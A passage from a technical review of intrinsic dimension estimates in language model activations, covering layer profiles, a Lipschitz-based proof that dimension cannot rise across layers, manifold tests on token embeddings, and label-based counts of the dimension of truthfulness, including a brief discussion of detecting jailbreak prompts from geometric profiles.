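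Each of these curves holds the model, passages, number of points, estimator and k fixed, so only the layer changes. The comparison with shuffled text is slightly less controlled, because k can differ too. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each collection, the estimates stayed low in every layer, which suggests that the peak depends on meaningful text. Shuffling preserves word frequencies, so it controls well for vocabulary. But they chose k by eye for each dataset, from a range where the estimate looked stable, and for Llama on one collection they used 32 for ordinary text and 128 for shuffled text. They showed that halving or doubling k barely changed the estimates for ordinary text, but these two values differ by a factor of four.

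Comparisons between models are even less controlled, because the models also differ in architecture and training data. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, an earlier peak in intrinsic dimension was associated with better next-word prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the prediction error). These combinations include only five models, each with three text collections, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent cases would.

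*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) gives the best argument for comparing estimates within one model. A model's layers share an architecture, a training objective, and the same training data in the same order, which removes many possible confounders. Cheng and Antonello trained linear models to predict brain activity from each layer's activations, using brain scans of three people listening to 20 hours of podcasts. Layers with higher estimates predicted brain activity better, and the average correlation between estimates and prediction performance ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across four language models.

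The effective rank at 99% of the variance did about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.96. The participation ratio also did well in the three OPT models, but its correlation in Pythia was −0.05. So the result does not depend on using a nearest-neighbour estimator, though it can depend on the choice of linear measure. The list of shared factors also omits the shape of the cloud, which is the subject of Schulte and Rügamer's objection.

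### Estimates and multiple-choice decisions

Joshi and colleagues connect the profile with the layer at which the correct answer becomes readable. They gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models. At each layer, they multiplied the last token's residual stream activation by the matrix that normally converts the final layer's activation into a score for each vocabulary token. This shows how often the model would be right if it had to answer from that layer.

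On science questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always followed the peak in the estimates. On COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, the peak was more pronounced, and accuracy jumped as the estimate fell. This peak appeared only where accuracy rose well above the baseline. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model compresses information just before it reaches an answer, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

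There are a few reasons to be cautious about the peak as a marker of decisions:

- The clear peak is in the feed-forward output, while the accuracy comes from the residual stream, where the estimates change more smoothly. The peak and the jump therefore belong to different vectors.
- In arithmetic problems without answer options, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise just after the estimate reached a *low* point.
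- The final layer's estimate was a poor guide to accuracy. The two were negatively correlated in the Llama family, but the strength varied a lot between datasets, and the correlation disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

Within one curve, the model, questions, prompt template and token position are fixed. The template changes between datasets, so the different profiles for MMLU and COPA may partly reflect wording. Joshi and colleagues also found that adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the final-layer estimate, but the examples also change the text of every prompt. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work on MMLU that found the reverse, with estimates rising as the number of examples increased. It is hard to tell from these results alone whether a useful example should raise or lower the dimension.

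### Changes during training

In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) compare the same model at different stages of training, and say they are more interested in changes in dimension than in absolute values. They collect the activations of all the tokens in a sample of texts, usually at the final layer, and randomly select 60,000. For each selected activation, they run TwoNN on its 128 nearest neighbours, then average the estimates.

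Their first experiment has unusually good controls. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a dataset of dialogues. The architecture and tokenizer stayed the same, so each token's activation in the original model had a counterpart in the fine-tuned one. On MultiWOZ dialogues outside the training set, the local estimates fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles, the differences were only 0.08 and 0.1. The change must come from what fine-tuning did to the activations, because the tokens, sample size and neighbourhood size were fixed.

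The other experiments follow the mean estimate through training:

| Task | What happened to the mean local estimate | What happened to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 197, in a two-layer transformer | Rose, then fell in the runs that generalised; rose and stayed mostly flat with 10% or 15% of the sums as training data | Accuracy on unseen sums began to rise at the same time as the fall |
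| Tracking what a user wants in a dialogue | Fell until about 25,000 batches, then levelled off | Accuracy on unseen dialogues levelled off at about the same time |
| Recognising emotions in dialogue | Fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 | Loss on unseen data rose strongly after the first epoch |

The addition task is an example of *grokking*, where a model fits its training data early and generalises much later. The estimate, computed only from the training data, gave some indication of which runs would generalise, while training accuracy was almost perfect in all of them. In the dialogue task, the validation loss was lowest after 7,500 batches, but stopping there would have been too early. The emotion task is less clear, because the model continued to improve on rare emotions while it got worse on common ones.

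In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that drops in the mean local dimension tend to accompany and predict later gains in performance. In the addition task, the drop coincided with the start of the gain, so it gave little advance warning. The rule also doesn't seem to hold for training in general. Estimates rose throughout Pythia's initial training in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and Yin and colleagues saw them rise along with accuracy during fine-tuning. But both of these studies used the last token of each text, while Ruppik and colleagues pooled tokens from all positions, so the estimates describe different point clouds. Ruppik and colleagues also warn against comparing their values between architectures.

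### Prompts as clouds of tokens

The cloud can also come from a single prompt, with one point per token. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated the dimension for 2,244 prompts at every layer of four models. They cut every prompt to 1,024 tokens so that length could not affect the comparison and used the same Gride scale throughout.

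The estimates again peaked in the early to middle layers, but shuffling the tokens raised the peak, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' work it had lowered it. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that tokens within a coherent prompt share a subject, which keeps their cloud compact, and shuffling breaks this up. Cheng and colleagues' points were the last tokens of thousands of unrelated passages, which have no shared subject for shuffling to disrupt. Even the direction of a difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the points are.

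The estimates also rose with surprisal, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that come next. For OPT-6.7b, the rank correlation was about 0.7. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a higher-dimensional cloud in the last layer leads to more spread-out predictions, and derive this relation in a simplified case.

They then trained a linear classifier to detect malicious prompts from each prompt's estimates, one per layer of Llama-3-8B. Each of the three datasets contained 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts, all between 500 and 1,000 tokens long. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of two published safety classifiers and a linear classifier trained on the entropy of each layer's next-token predictions, a measure of how uncertain those predictions are.

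| Dataset | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard | Entropy | Dimension profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Attacks | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Accuracies of 90% to 94% are impressive for a few dozen numbers per prompt. However, the profile and entropy classifiers were trained on labelled examples from each dataset, while the safety classifiers were not. The method also needs long prompts, because a short one gives the estimator few points. With 100 to 200 tokens, accuracy was 0.79 on malicious prompts, 0.60 on jailbreaks and 0.89 on attacks. Viswanathan and colleagues consider the estimates reliable only from about 500 tokens, and most ordinary questions to a chatbot are shorter than that.

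The detector experiment also controls for less than the earlier comparison. The model, estimator and scale are the same for all prompts, but one prompt may have twice as many tokens as another, and the number of points affects the estimate. If malicious prompts in a dataset tend to be longer, the classifier can use that difference in length. In the attacks dataset, the benign texts also came from a different source, the Pile, a general text collection.

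### Why a detector is not evidence of a concept

A detector like this shows that two groups of prompts produce clouds with different geometry, but that doesn't establish that the profile picks up a concept of malice in the model. In the shuffling experiment, dimension profiles also differ clearly between ordinary and shuffled prompts. Shuffled text is harder to predict and its tokens are less closely related, so the difference gives no reason to think that the model has a concept of shuffledness.

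The same could be true of malicious prompts. A jailbreak may contain role-play, odd formatting or several unrelated instructions, and any of these could change the distances between tokens. This explanation is more plausible because the entropy classifier, which used only a measure of uncertainty, did slightly better on two of the datasets. Viswanathan and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on one dataset often worked on another. They suggest that malicious prompts share a geometric footprint, but a shared unusual style would also explain this result.

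Moving or rotating a whole cloud of activations doesn't change the distances within it, so the intrinsic dimension estimate stays the same. Two prompts could therefore have identical profiles even if their activations lie in completely different parts of activation space. If the model represents malice as a direction, the profile lacks the information needed to find it. The category "malicious" comes from the labels people gave the prompts, and the classifier only learns which profiles go with which labels.

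A fairer test would use malicious and benign prompts that match in source, length, style and surprisal. If the estimates still distinguished the two groups, that would rule out the simplest alternative explanations, but it would not show that the model uses the difference.

### The same number of points but different words

Even with the same model, estimator, scale and number of points, a comparison can mislead if one set of inputs contains many more distinct words than the other. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares Gride estimates for the last token's activations in Qwen3-8B on 10,000 passages ending in nouns and 10,000 ending in prepositions. Nouns had clearly higher estimates in nearly every layer, but there were over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind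 and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimates. The first result therefore doesn't show that the model represents nouns more richly.

The reversal comes from which points count as neighbours. Activations for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. Suppose there are N passages and n different final words, so that each word has m = N/n passages. If the estimator looks as far as the k-th neighbour and k is smaller than m, all the neighbours can be the same word. The estimate then describes how one word's activations vary with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. Once k reaches m, at least one neighbour must be a different word. Their version of Gride compares the k-th neighbour with neighbour number k/2, so both must be different words once k/2 reaches m. The estimate then describes how words are arranged relative to each other,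 the global regime. The change begins at

$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

With 10,000 passages and k = 128, this is about 78 words. In the first comparison, nouns averaged fewer than 4 passages per word and prepositions averaged over 200, so the two estimates mostly measured different things.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula on 11 datasets of 10,000 passages each, whose final words ranged from a single repeated noun to 10,000 different ones. More variety in the final words lowered the estimate below the threshold and raised it above. This reversal occurred where the formula predicts at all six scales tested, and again with the MLE and in seven other models. The clustering assumption held almost perfectly in the early and middle layers. In the final layers, the share of same-word neighbours dropped to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the most varied datasets, still far above chance.

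These results support the abstraction-phase interpretation in one respect, because the peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes and was fairly stable across scales. A second, sharper peak in the later layers appeared only in datasets near the threshold, and Osman and colleagues regard it as an artefact of the switch between regimes. Cheng and colleagues had also seen a smaller second peak near the output, which they did not analyse. Their passages ended at arbitrary words, so a common word like "the" would have ended hundreds of them and a rare word only one. With k around 32, their estimates probably mixed the two regimes, and their second peak may also be an artefact of the switch.

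## The case that the estimates do not track the dimension of activations

The rise in the estimates over the early layers is the best-known result in this area and the hardest to reconcile with the definition of dimension. At the 2026 meeting of AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, Schulte and Rügamer presented a proof that the dimension of activations can't rise from one layer to the next. The increase in the estimates must therefore come from something other than a rise in dimension.

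### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

The proof needs one property of neural network layers. A map f is Lipschitz if there is a finite constant K such that, for any two inputs a and b,

$$\|f(a) - f(b)\| \le K \, \|a - b\|$$

A layer with K = 3 can at most triple the distance between two activations. K can be very large as long as it is finite. The square root has no finite K, because its slope grows without limit near zero.

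Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual additions and normalisation are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs but not over all possible inputs, so Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to bounded sets where necessary. They also list discontinuous operations, such as the top-k gating that sends a token to a few of a model's sub-networks. This exception matters little, because each route is Lipschitz by itself and switching between a finite number of routes can't raise the dimension either.

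The theorem is about the pointwise dimension, the limit of log P(x, r) / log r that the common estimators target. Let P(x, r) again be the probability that a random point falls within r of x, and let Q(y, r) be the same probability around y = f(x), the position of x after the layer. Every point within r of x ends up within Kr of y, so

$$Q(y, Kr) \ge P(x, r)$$

Now take logarithms and divide by log(Kr). This is negative once Kr is below 1, so the inequality reverses:

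$$\frac{\log Q(y, Kr)}{\log (Kr)} \le \frac{\log P(x, r)}{\log K + \log r}$$

As r shrinks to zero, log r goes to minus infinity while log K stays fixed, so K stops mattering. The left side becomes the dimension after the layer and the right side becomes the dimension before it:

$$d_{\text{after}}(y) \le d_{\text{before}}(x)$$

Applying this to one layer after another shows that the dimension can fall, as when a network flattens a sheet into a line, but can never rise. Continuity alone wouldn't guarantee this, since some continuous curves fill a whole square. Such a curve has to pull some nearby points apart by factors with no upper limit, which a Lipschitz map can't do. Schulte and Rügamer show that the same result holds for the Hausdorff dimension, which is defined for a whole set by covering it with smaller and smaller pieces.

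### Estimates that rise anyway

Schulte and Rügamer then ran the usual estimators on real networks. For image networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, they used TwoNN on seven sets of 500 images, each from a different ImageNet category. For language models, they applied Gride to the last token's activation from each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The estimates rose in the early layers of both kinds of network.

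Schulte and Rügamer's simulations confirm that the estimates are too low in high dimensions, but a consistent bias of that kind can't explain why they rise with depth, because it would only let them stay level or fall. The theorem therefore undermines comparisons between layers as well as the absolute values.

Mixing categories can't explain why the estimates rise. Images of dogs and images of cars might lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions, and a pooled estimate would mix them. But the pointwise theorem applies at each point, so the dimension can't rise on any one manifold. The Hausdorff dimension of a finite union of manifolds can't rise either, because it equals that of the highest-dimensional member. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for each ImageNet category separately, first in ResNet-34 and then in other convolutional networks, the estimates still rose.

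### A gap in the argument for language models

The argument is less complete for transformers than for convolutional networks. The theorem applies when a map takes one cloud of points to another, and in a convolutional network the whole output of one layer is the input to the next. In a language model, researchers usually keep only the last token's activation, but attention computes that activation from every earlier position as well. The last-token cloud at the next layer is therefore not a function of the current layer's last-token cloud alone.

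Suppose 10,000 passages all end in the word "bank". In models like Llama, which don't add position information to the token vectors at the input, the last-token vectors start out identical, so their cloud is a single point with dimension zero. After the first layer, attention has added information from the rest of each passage and the points differ. If we treat the variation between passages as continuous, the true dimension of the last-token cloud has gone up. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the new variation was already present at the other positions. The dimension of the activations at all positions taken together still can't rise.

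The same gap affects Schulte and Rügamer's results for vision transformers, where they used the activation of a special "class" token. This token starts from the same vector for every image, so a rising estimate for one token position isn't by itself a contradiction, though it is one for convolutional networks.

### Why finite text has dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer give a second argument about language models that avoids this gap. A vocabulary contains a finite number of tokens, and every prompt has a finite length. One could therefore list all possible prompts in order of length. The list is infinite, but every prompt has a place in it, so the set of prompts is countable. At a given layer, a deterministic model produces one activation for each position in each prompt, so the set of possible activations is also countable, however attention combines the positions.

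Any countable set has a Hausdorff dimension of zero. For the pointwise dimension, suppose that an activation x occurs with probability c, which is greater than zero. Even the smallest ball around x contains at least that much probability, so for r below 1

$$0 \le \frac{\log P(x, r)}{\log r} \le \frac{\log c}{\log r} \to 0$$

The dimension is therefore zero in every layer of every language model. The estimates rise while the dimension stays at zero, so formally they do not track it. But the pointwise dimension is also useless as a target for estimation, because it would be zero for ordinary text, shuffled text, trained models and untrained ones. A researcher who reports an estimate of 12 doesn't mean that a better estimator would have given 0.

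Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this argument to images, although a digital image also has a finite number of possible pixel values. They regard those values as an approximation to continuous light, whereas words are discrete and have no smooth path between them. This distinction is reasonable, but researchers who estimate dimension from text also idealise, by treating 10,000 activations as a sample from some smooth shape that fits well at the distances between those activations. A limit at distance zero can't show whether such a shape exists, because the shape only has to fit at finite distances.

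### What changes between layers

The rise and fall appears in many independently trained networks, so something must cause it. Schulte and Rügamer first look for the cause in the distances from each activation to its neighbours. In the language models, these distances grow with depth, and in the early layers those to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. This pushes their ratios towards 1, which raises the estimated dimension. For example, if a point's first two neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, their ratio is 1.10, and the estimate from that point alone is 1/ln 1.10, or about 10.5. If a layer moves both neighbours 10 units farther away, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the estimate rises to about 20.5. In later layers, the far neighbours move away slightly faster than the near ones, and the estimates fall a little.

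They then compare the estimates with four properties of the activations that might explain these changes. They exclude the language models' final layer from the main comparison because an extra normalisation step there changes the activations drastically.

| Property | Three language models | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of coordinates | 4,096 in every layer | Varies, but not in step with the estimates |
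| Average cosine similarity between activations | Nearly constant: about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral, 0.8 in Pythia | Varies in a different pattern from the estimates |
| Average length of the activation vectors | Grows with depth, like the neighbour distances | Tends to shrink with depth, also like the neighbour distances |
| Spectral entropy | Rises and falls with the estimates | Rises and falls with the estimates |

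The first two properties don't explain the profiles. Vector length more plausibly explains them in language models. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model adds context to the last token's activation at each layer, which moves the activations for different prompts into different regions of the space.

The length of the activation vectors can't fully explain the estimates, however. If a layer doubled every activation vector, all the neighbour distances would double too, so their ratios and the estimate would stay the same. In the convolutional networks, the vectors tend to get shorter while the estimates rise and fall. The estimate depends on whether the cloud of activations expands more in some directions than in others, which is why Schulte and Rügamer turn to entropy.

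Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total variance along the i-th principal component. The entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, S is ln m, so $e^S$ can be read as a number of equally strong directions. For a cloud with variances 6, 2, 1 and 1, the shares of the total variance are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so S is about 1.09 and $e^S$ is about 3.0. The theorem does not prevent this number from rising, because a layer can stretch a direction that previously had little variance.

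Schulte and Rügamer plot the entropy and the dimension estimates together and find similar curves in the language models, the convolutional networks and the vision transformers. They conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how the variance is distributed over linear directions. Their evidence is the resemblance between the curves, which doesn't show that one causes the other. Their conclusion is also in some tension with *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, which found no rise and fall with linear measures. Both results could be right, because a count with a threshold ignores small eigenvalues that still contribute to the entropy. Cheng and Antonello's brain-scan study had earlier found that two linear measures can give different results for the same model.

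### A strip that looks one-dimensional

An estimate can change while the dimension stays the same. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that if one coordinate of a manifold is multiplied by a large factor, the measured dimension will be one, even if the manifold has more dimensions.

A flat strip of length 1 and width 0.001 has two dimensions. If 500 random points lie on it, the average gap between points along its length is 0.002, twice the width. At distances r much larger than the width, a point has about 1,000r neighbours within r, so the count grows in proportion to r, as it would on a line. The count grows with the square of r only at distances well below 0.001, where most points have no neighbours.

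Suppose a layer multiplies the coordinate across the strip by 1,000, which turns the strip into a square. This map is Lipschitz with K = 1,000, and the dimension is still 2. The table gives approximate estimates averaged over many random samples, and includes a narrower strip for comparison. $e^S$ is the equivalent number of equally strong directions.

| Width | True dimension | TwoNN | Gride, 32nd and 64th neighbours | $e^S$ |
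|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At a width of 0.001, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.001 away, so the TwoNN estimate already partly reflects the second dimension. The Gride estimate, which uses wider neighbourhoods, doesn't reflect it at all. Both estimates and the entropy rise after the layer widens the strip, because a small existing variation is now large enough to be visible at the distance between neighbours. (The Gride estimate for the square stays below 2 because many of its neighbourhoods extend past the edges.) The estimates and the entropy don't always agree. For a circle, $e^S$ is 2, the same as the participation ratio, although a circle is one-dimensional.

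The proof removes this effect by taking the limit as r goes to zero. With K = 1,000, log K is 3 in base 10. At r = 0.0001, log r is −4, so the denominator on the right of the inequality is −1 instead of −4, and the bound is four times as loose as in the limit. The correction falls below 1% only when r is smaller than $10^{-300}$, which is far too small for the number formats used to store activations. The theorem is correct, but it barely constrains what an estimator should find at the distances between 10,000 activations.

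Some researchers therefore define dimension at finite distances. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) defines it as the power that relates the typical distance between nearest neighbours to the density of points. By that definition, the thin strip is close to one-dimensional for a sample of 500, and the layer does raise its dimension. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats a sheet of paper as locally three-dimensional, because it has thickness, but globally two-dimensional, even when crumpled.

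Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator's values should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This is a sensible minimum requirement for estimating the limit at distance zero. But an estimator that perfectly measured growth at a fixed distance would fail this test on the strip, so the requirement should not apply to estimators used only to describe the cloud at that distance.

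### Token embeddings and the manifold hypothesis

The theorem assumes that language data lie on a smooth manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this assumption for token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary before it processes any context.

For each token, they count how many other tokens lie within a distance r and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope is the local dimension. If the tokens lie on a smooth manifold without much curvature, the slope should stay the same as r grows. They also test a more flexible hypothesis, that the tokens lie on a fiber bundle, which allows a high dimension at short distances and a lower one farther out. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise. A token counts against a hypothesis if its slope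 changes in a way the hypothesis rules out, at a significance level of 0.001.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject the manifold hypothesis | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand, and the fiber bundle hypothesis for even fewer. One genuine exception is enough to show that a set isn't a manifold, but it doesn't make the assumption useless elsewhere. Strong curvature could also cause the rejections. The test is valid only up to a certain distance, which Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

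The case also rests on the variation in local dimension between tokens. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the estimates for the middle half of GPT-2's tokens range from 20 to 531 at the smaller radius. Some of this variation may be estimation error, but the difference between the two radii is hard to dismiss, since the median falls by a factor of 8 in Mistral and 28 in GPT-2. "The dimension of the token embeddings" therefore has no clear meaning unless a distance is specified.

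The choice of radius also affects one of Robinson and colleagues' conclusions. They prove that irregularities in the embeddings generally persist into a model's output if, among other conditions, twice the dimension is less than the number of coordinates. All four models satisfy this condition with the larger-radius estimates, but only Mistral and Pythia do with the smaller-radius ones. GPT-2 narrowly fails because twice its estimated dimension of 389 is 778, and it has 768 coordinates.

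These results concern the input vectors and don't automatically apply to activations in later layers, where the same token has a different activation in each context. But they undermine the practice of assuming a single smooth manifold and then estimating its dimension.

### What an estimate still describes

Later work has tended to accept the theorem or ignore it. Osman and colleagues cite the critique without disputing it, and their distinction between local and global regimes fits the view that an estimate depends on distance. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still describes TwoNN estimates as the number of local degrees of freedom. Its estimates rise through the layers, peak in the middle-to-deep layers and fall near the output, and this profile is visible early in training. That is good evidence that the profile is stable, but it doesn't show that the estimates count dimensions.

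Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, accept the distinction between an estimator's behaviour and the true dimension, and use layer profiles to study the geometry instead. Their method simulates a cloud of points for each candidate dimension and chooses the dimension whose cloud best matches the data's neighbour distances and angles. One version also requires the average angle between neighbours to match, while the other ignores differences in that average. In four convolutional networks, the estimates from TwoNN, the MLE and the version that ignores the average angle all rose and then fell across the layers. Where that version's estimates peaked, its medians were 115 to 248, while the version that matches the average angle gave medians of 17 to 37 from the same activations and neighbour distances.

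The gap may come from differences in vector length. Huang and colleagues applied the same two ways of handling angles, with a slightly different distance measure, to a simulated cloud with a true dimension of 70. When they varied the lengths of the vectors, the estimate that matched the average angle fell from 72 to 23, while the other stayed at 67. Nobody knows the true dimension of the real activations, so we can't tell from the simulation which version is right for them. But the shape of the profile changes much less between methods than its height does.

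An estimate of 12 therefore means that, in the sample and at the distances measured, the number of neighbours around a typical activation grows with distance roughly as it would in a 12-dimensional cloud. The activations may vary in more than 12 independent directions, because directions with less variation than the typical neighbour distance hardly affect the estimate. The next layer may amplify one of these directions. Comparing estimates across layers can therefore still be useful, since a rise may mean that the network has amplified a difference between texts that was previously too small to affect the neighbour distances.

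## The case for counting dimensions with labels and interventions

None of the estimates described so far depend on which sentences are true or which requests are harmful. Some researchers therefore argue that a concept's dimension has to be measured with respect to the concept. They use labels to find the directions along which activations vary with the concept, then change the activations along those directions and check whether the model behaves as if the concept had changed. Cho and colleagues give the fullest example, with intrinsic, discriminative and causal dimensions for whether an answer is correct.

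### Three counts for one concept

Cho and colleagues studied 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions each have correct and incorrect answers. They gave each model a question with one of its answers and kept the residual stream activation at the last token. Both kinds of answer follow the same questions, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic. Linear probes at each model's best layer had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

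| Count | Method | Uses labels | Result at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension of all the activations | MLE, averaged over 5 to 20 neighbours | No | 8 to 12 |
| Discriminative dimension | Partial least squares | Yes | 2 to 8 |
| Causal dimension | Distributed alignment search | Yes | 1 to 5 |

The discriminative dimension was measured in all 11 models, but the causal dimension in only five. The first number is also much less stable than it appears in the table, because the MLE ranged from 20 to 55 in early layers.

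### What the label-free estimate misses

Layers with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to have better probes. The correlation was −0.43, so dimension accounted for about 18% of the variance in AUC. This correlation may partly reflect depth, since dimension and AUC both change from layer to layer. In Mistral-7B, the intrinsic dimension rose from 25 at layer 25 to over 80 in the last layers, but the best probe was at layer 23, before the rise. Cho and colleagues conclude that the orientation of a subspace matters more than its size.

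Cho and colleagues also found that Yin and colleagues' detector performed near chance on TruthfulQA. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.58 in nine models, even though they chose the sign of the score that favoured the method. A simple classifier that used labels reached 0.78 to 0.94 on the same activations. This wasn't an exact replication, because Cho and colleagues used 20 neighbours and ready-made answers, whereas Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours and the model's own answers. The result still counts against the idea that the dimension close to an activation can be used to tell whether the answer is correct.

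In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested more broadly which properties of a set of activations predict how well steering will work. They used six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets: 26 on personas, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. Each item has a prompt with a desired and an undesired completion. The steering vector μ is the average difference between the activations for the two completions. They added λμ to the model's activations for a range of λ values and measured how quickly the model's preference for the desired completion rose as λ increased. They call this slope "steerability".

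They ran TwoNN on the difference vectors, one for each pair of completions, and compared the estimate with three other measures. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two classes:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two sets of activations, and the trace Tr sums the variances of the coordinates. Mean alignment is the average cosine similarity between μ and the individual difference vectors. Manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are needed to keep the two sets linearly separable. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability over all combinations of dataset and layer.

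| Measure | Range over the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

In every model, intrinsic dimension was the weakest predictor of how easy steering was, and its correlation nearly vanished after controlling for layer. The correlation was negative for persona datasets (−0.07 to −0.29) but positive for safety (0.40 to 0.62) and truthfulness (0.19 to 0.55). A researcher who inferred from persona datasets that low dimension predicts easy steering would be wrong about safety datasets.

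We should expect a weak result because moving a whole cloud of points doesn't change the distances within it. The steering vector μ is the average of the difference vectors. If μ were ten times as long or pointed in another direction, but the difference vectors' deviations from it stayed the same, TwoNN would give the same estimate.

The signal-to-noise ratio has a partly built-in advantage in predicting steerability. The intervention adds λμ, so a longer μ changes the activations more for the same λ, and the ratio also increases with the length of μ. But length can't explain the whole correlation. On the persona datasets, squared length alone had correlations of −0.03 and 0.12 with steerability in the two Llama models, while the ratio had 0.70 and 0.65.

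Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations in which they knew a feature's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely μ matched that direction. For intrinsic dimension, the correlation was −0.42 across all simulations, but the median correlation was 0.006 within groups of simulations that had the same number and arrangement of features. The intrinsic dimension estimate varied with the background features and gave almost no information about whether μ matched the true direction. These results are all correlations, and the steering results come only from multiple-choice questions.

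### Partial least squares

Partial least squares finds directions one at a time:

1. Find the direction along which the activations have the greatest covariance with the labels.
2. Record each activation's position along it, and subtract whatever this position predicts about the other coordinates.
3. Repeat on what remains to get the next direction.

The discriminative dimension is the number of directions, k, at which a probe has the highest AUC on new questions. If a share p of the answers are correct, the covariance between an activation x and its label y is

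$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. The first direction is therefore always the difference between the two class means.

A yes-or-no label can need more than one direction. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first is s + n, where s is +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The second is just n. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, which has an AUC of 0.76 by itself. The second contains no information about correctness on its own, but subtracting it from the first leaves exactly s and raises the AUC to 1, so the discriminative dimension is 2.

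The final classifier in this example still uses one direction, (1, −1). Any linear probe trained on k directions also uses one, because a weighted sum of positions along k directions is a position along one combined direction. A discriminative dimension of 5 therefore means that the method performed best when it combined five directions into one, not that the model represents correctness with five variables.

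The table gives the AUC on TruthfulQA for five of the 11 models.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.810 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

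Cho and colleagues consider the decline after the peak the informative part. They argue that if the signal were spread over many directions, adding directions should at worst make no difference.

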